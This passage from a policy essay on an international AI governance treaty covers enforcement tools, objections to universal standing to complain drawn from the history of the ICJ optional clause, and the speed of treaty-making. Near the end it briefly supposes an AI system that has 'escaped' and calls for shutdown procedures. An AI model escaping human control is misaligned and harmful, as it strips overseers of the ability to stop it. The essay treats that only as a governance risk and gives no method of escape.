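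Baker suggests offering reluctant states access to advanced AI systems, and help in using them, in return for accepting the restrictions. Members could also deny AI chips to outsiders, a measure similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. This would work only if the main chip suppliers took part, and it would put little pressure on a host state that makes its own chips.

The UN Security Council can bind every state without a new treaty. In 2004 it required all states to adopt laws to prevent terrorists and other private groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI would bind countries that had refused to join a treaty, but the United States and China could each veto it.

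### Objections to universal standing

Governments might bring complaints to gain an advantage over a rival, for example by slowing its laboratories or obtaining its technical secrets. States do use jurisdiction tactically. Penny recounts that Iran accepted the optional clause for a narrow set of disputes in June 2023 and sued Canada the next day.

But cases by uninjured states are rare, even though the torture and genocide conventions have many parties. Suing another government is expensive and damages relations with it, and few governments will do so merely to harass a competitor. A complaint can also be justified even if the government bringing it has selfish motives. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its executive council reject frivolous or abusive inspection requests, and it requires inspectors to protect confidential information. An AI treaty could copy both safeguards. It could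 also make new parties wait a year before suing, as Britain and Canada do under the optional clause. But the host states should not control the body that screens complaints, or they could block well-founded ones too.

The risk that host states will refuse to join is more serious. France ended its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in January 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests. The United States gave notice that it was ending its own acceptance in October 1985, less than a year after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's claims. Britain narrowed its acceptance after the Marshall Islands case. BASIC's *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons* reproduces the minister's statement that the new declaration incorporated arguments Britain had made in that case. Canada amended its declaration two months after Iran sued it.

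These governments seem to have objected mainly to binding judgments, and less to complaints by uninjured states. Nicaragua and Iran both claimed injuries of their own. The Montreal Protocol allows any party to complain about any other, and every UN member has joined it. If host states threatened not to join, negotiators could move the ICJ clause to an optional protocol and keep every party's right to complain to a committee. They would lose the possibility of binding orders, but a treaty without them that includes the United States and China would be worth more than one that neither joins.

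The last objection is that AI develops too quickly for any of this. Vanuatu announced its campaign for the climate opinion in September 2021, and the opinion came almost four years later. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) says the court process alone took two years. According to Baker, more than ten years passed between the first UN discussions on supervising nuclear material and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

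Governments can move faster after a shock. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it entered into force a month later. That convention was short and narrow, and an AI treaty with inspections would take longer. But after a shock, governments could agree similarly quickly on a first treaty covering incident reports and notice of large training runs, especially if lawyers had already drafted the text.

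Even under a good treaty, formal complaints would be most useful against slow failures, such as a licensing law that a government never passes or an inspectorate that it never funds. The ICJ can order interim measures within weeks if it has jurisdiction, but even that may be too late once a system has escaped. For emergencies, governments would need direct contacts and agreed shutdown procedures. In the September call, the leaders proposed exploring an institution that could also "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a meeting would let Z raise its concerns before a dangerous training run finished, without first accusing A of breaking the law.
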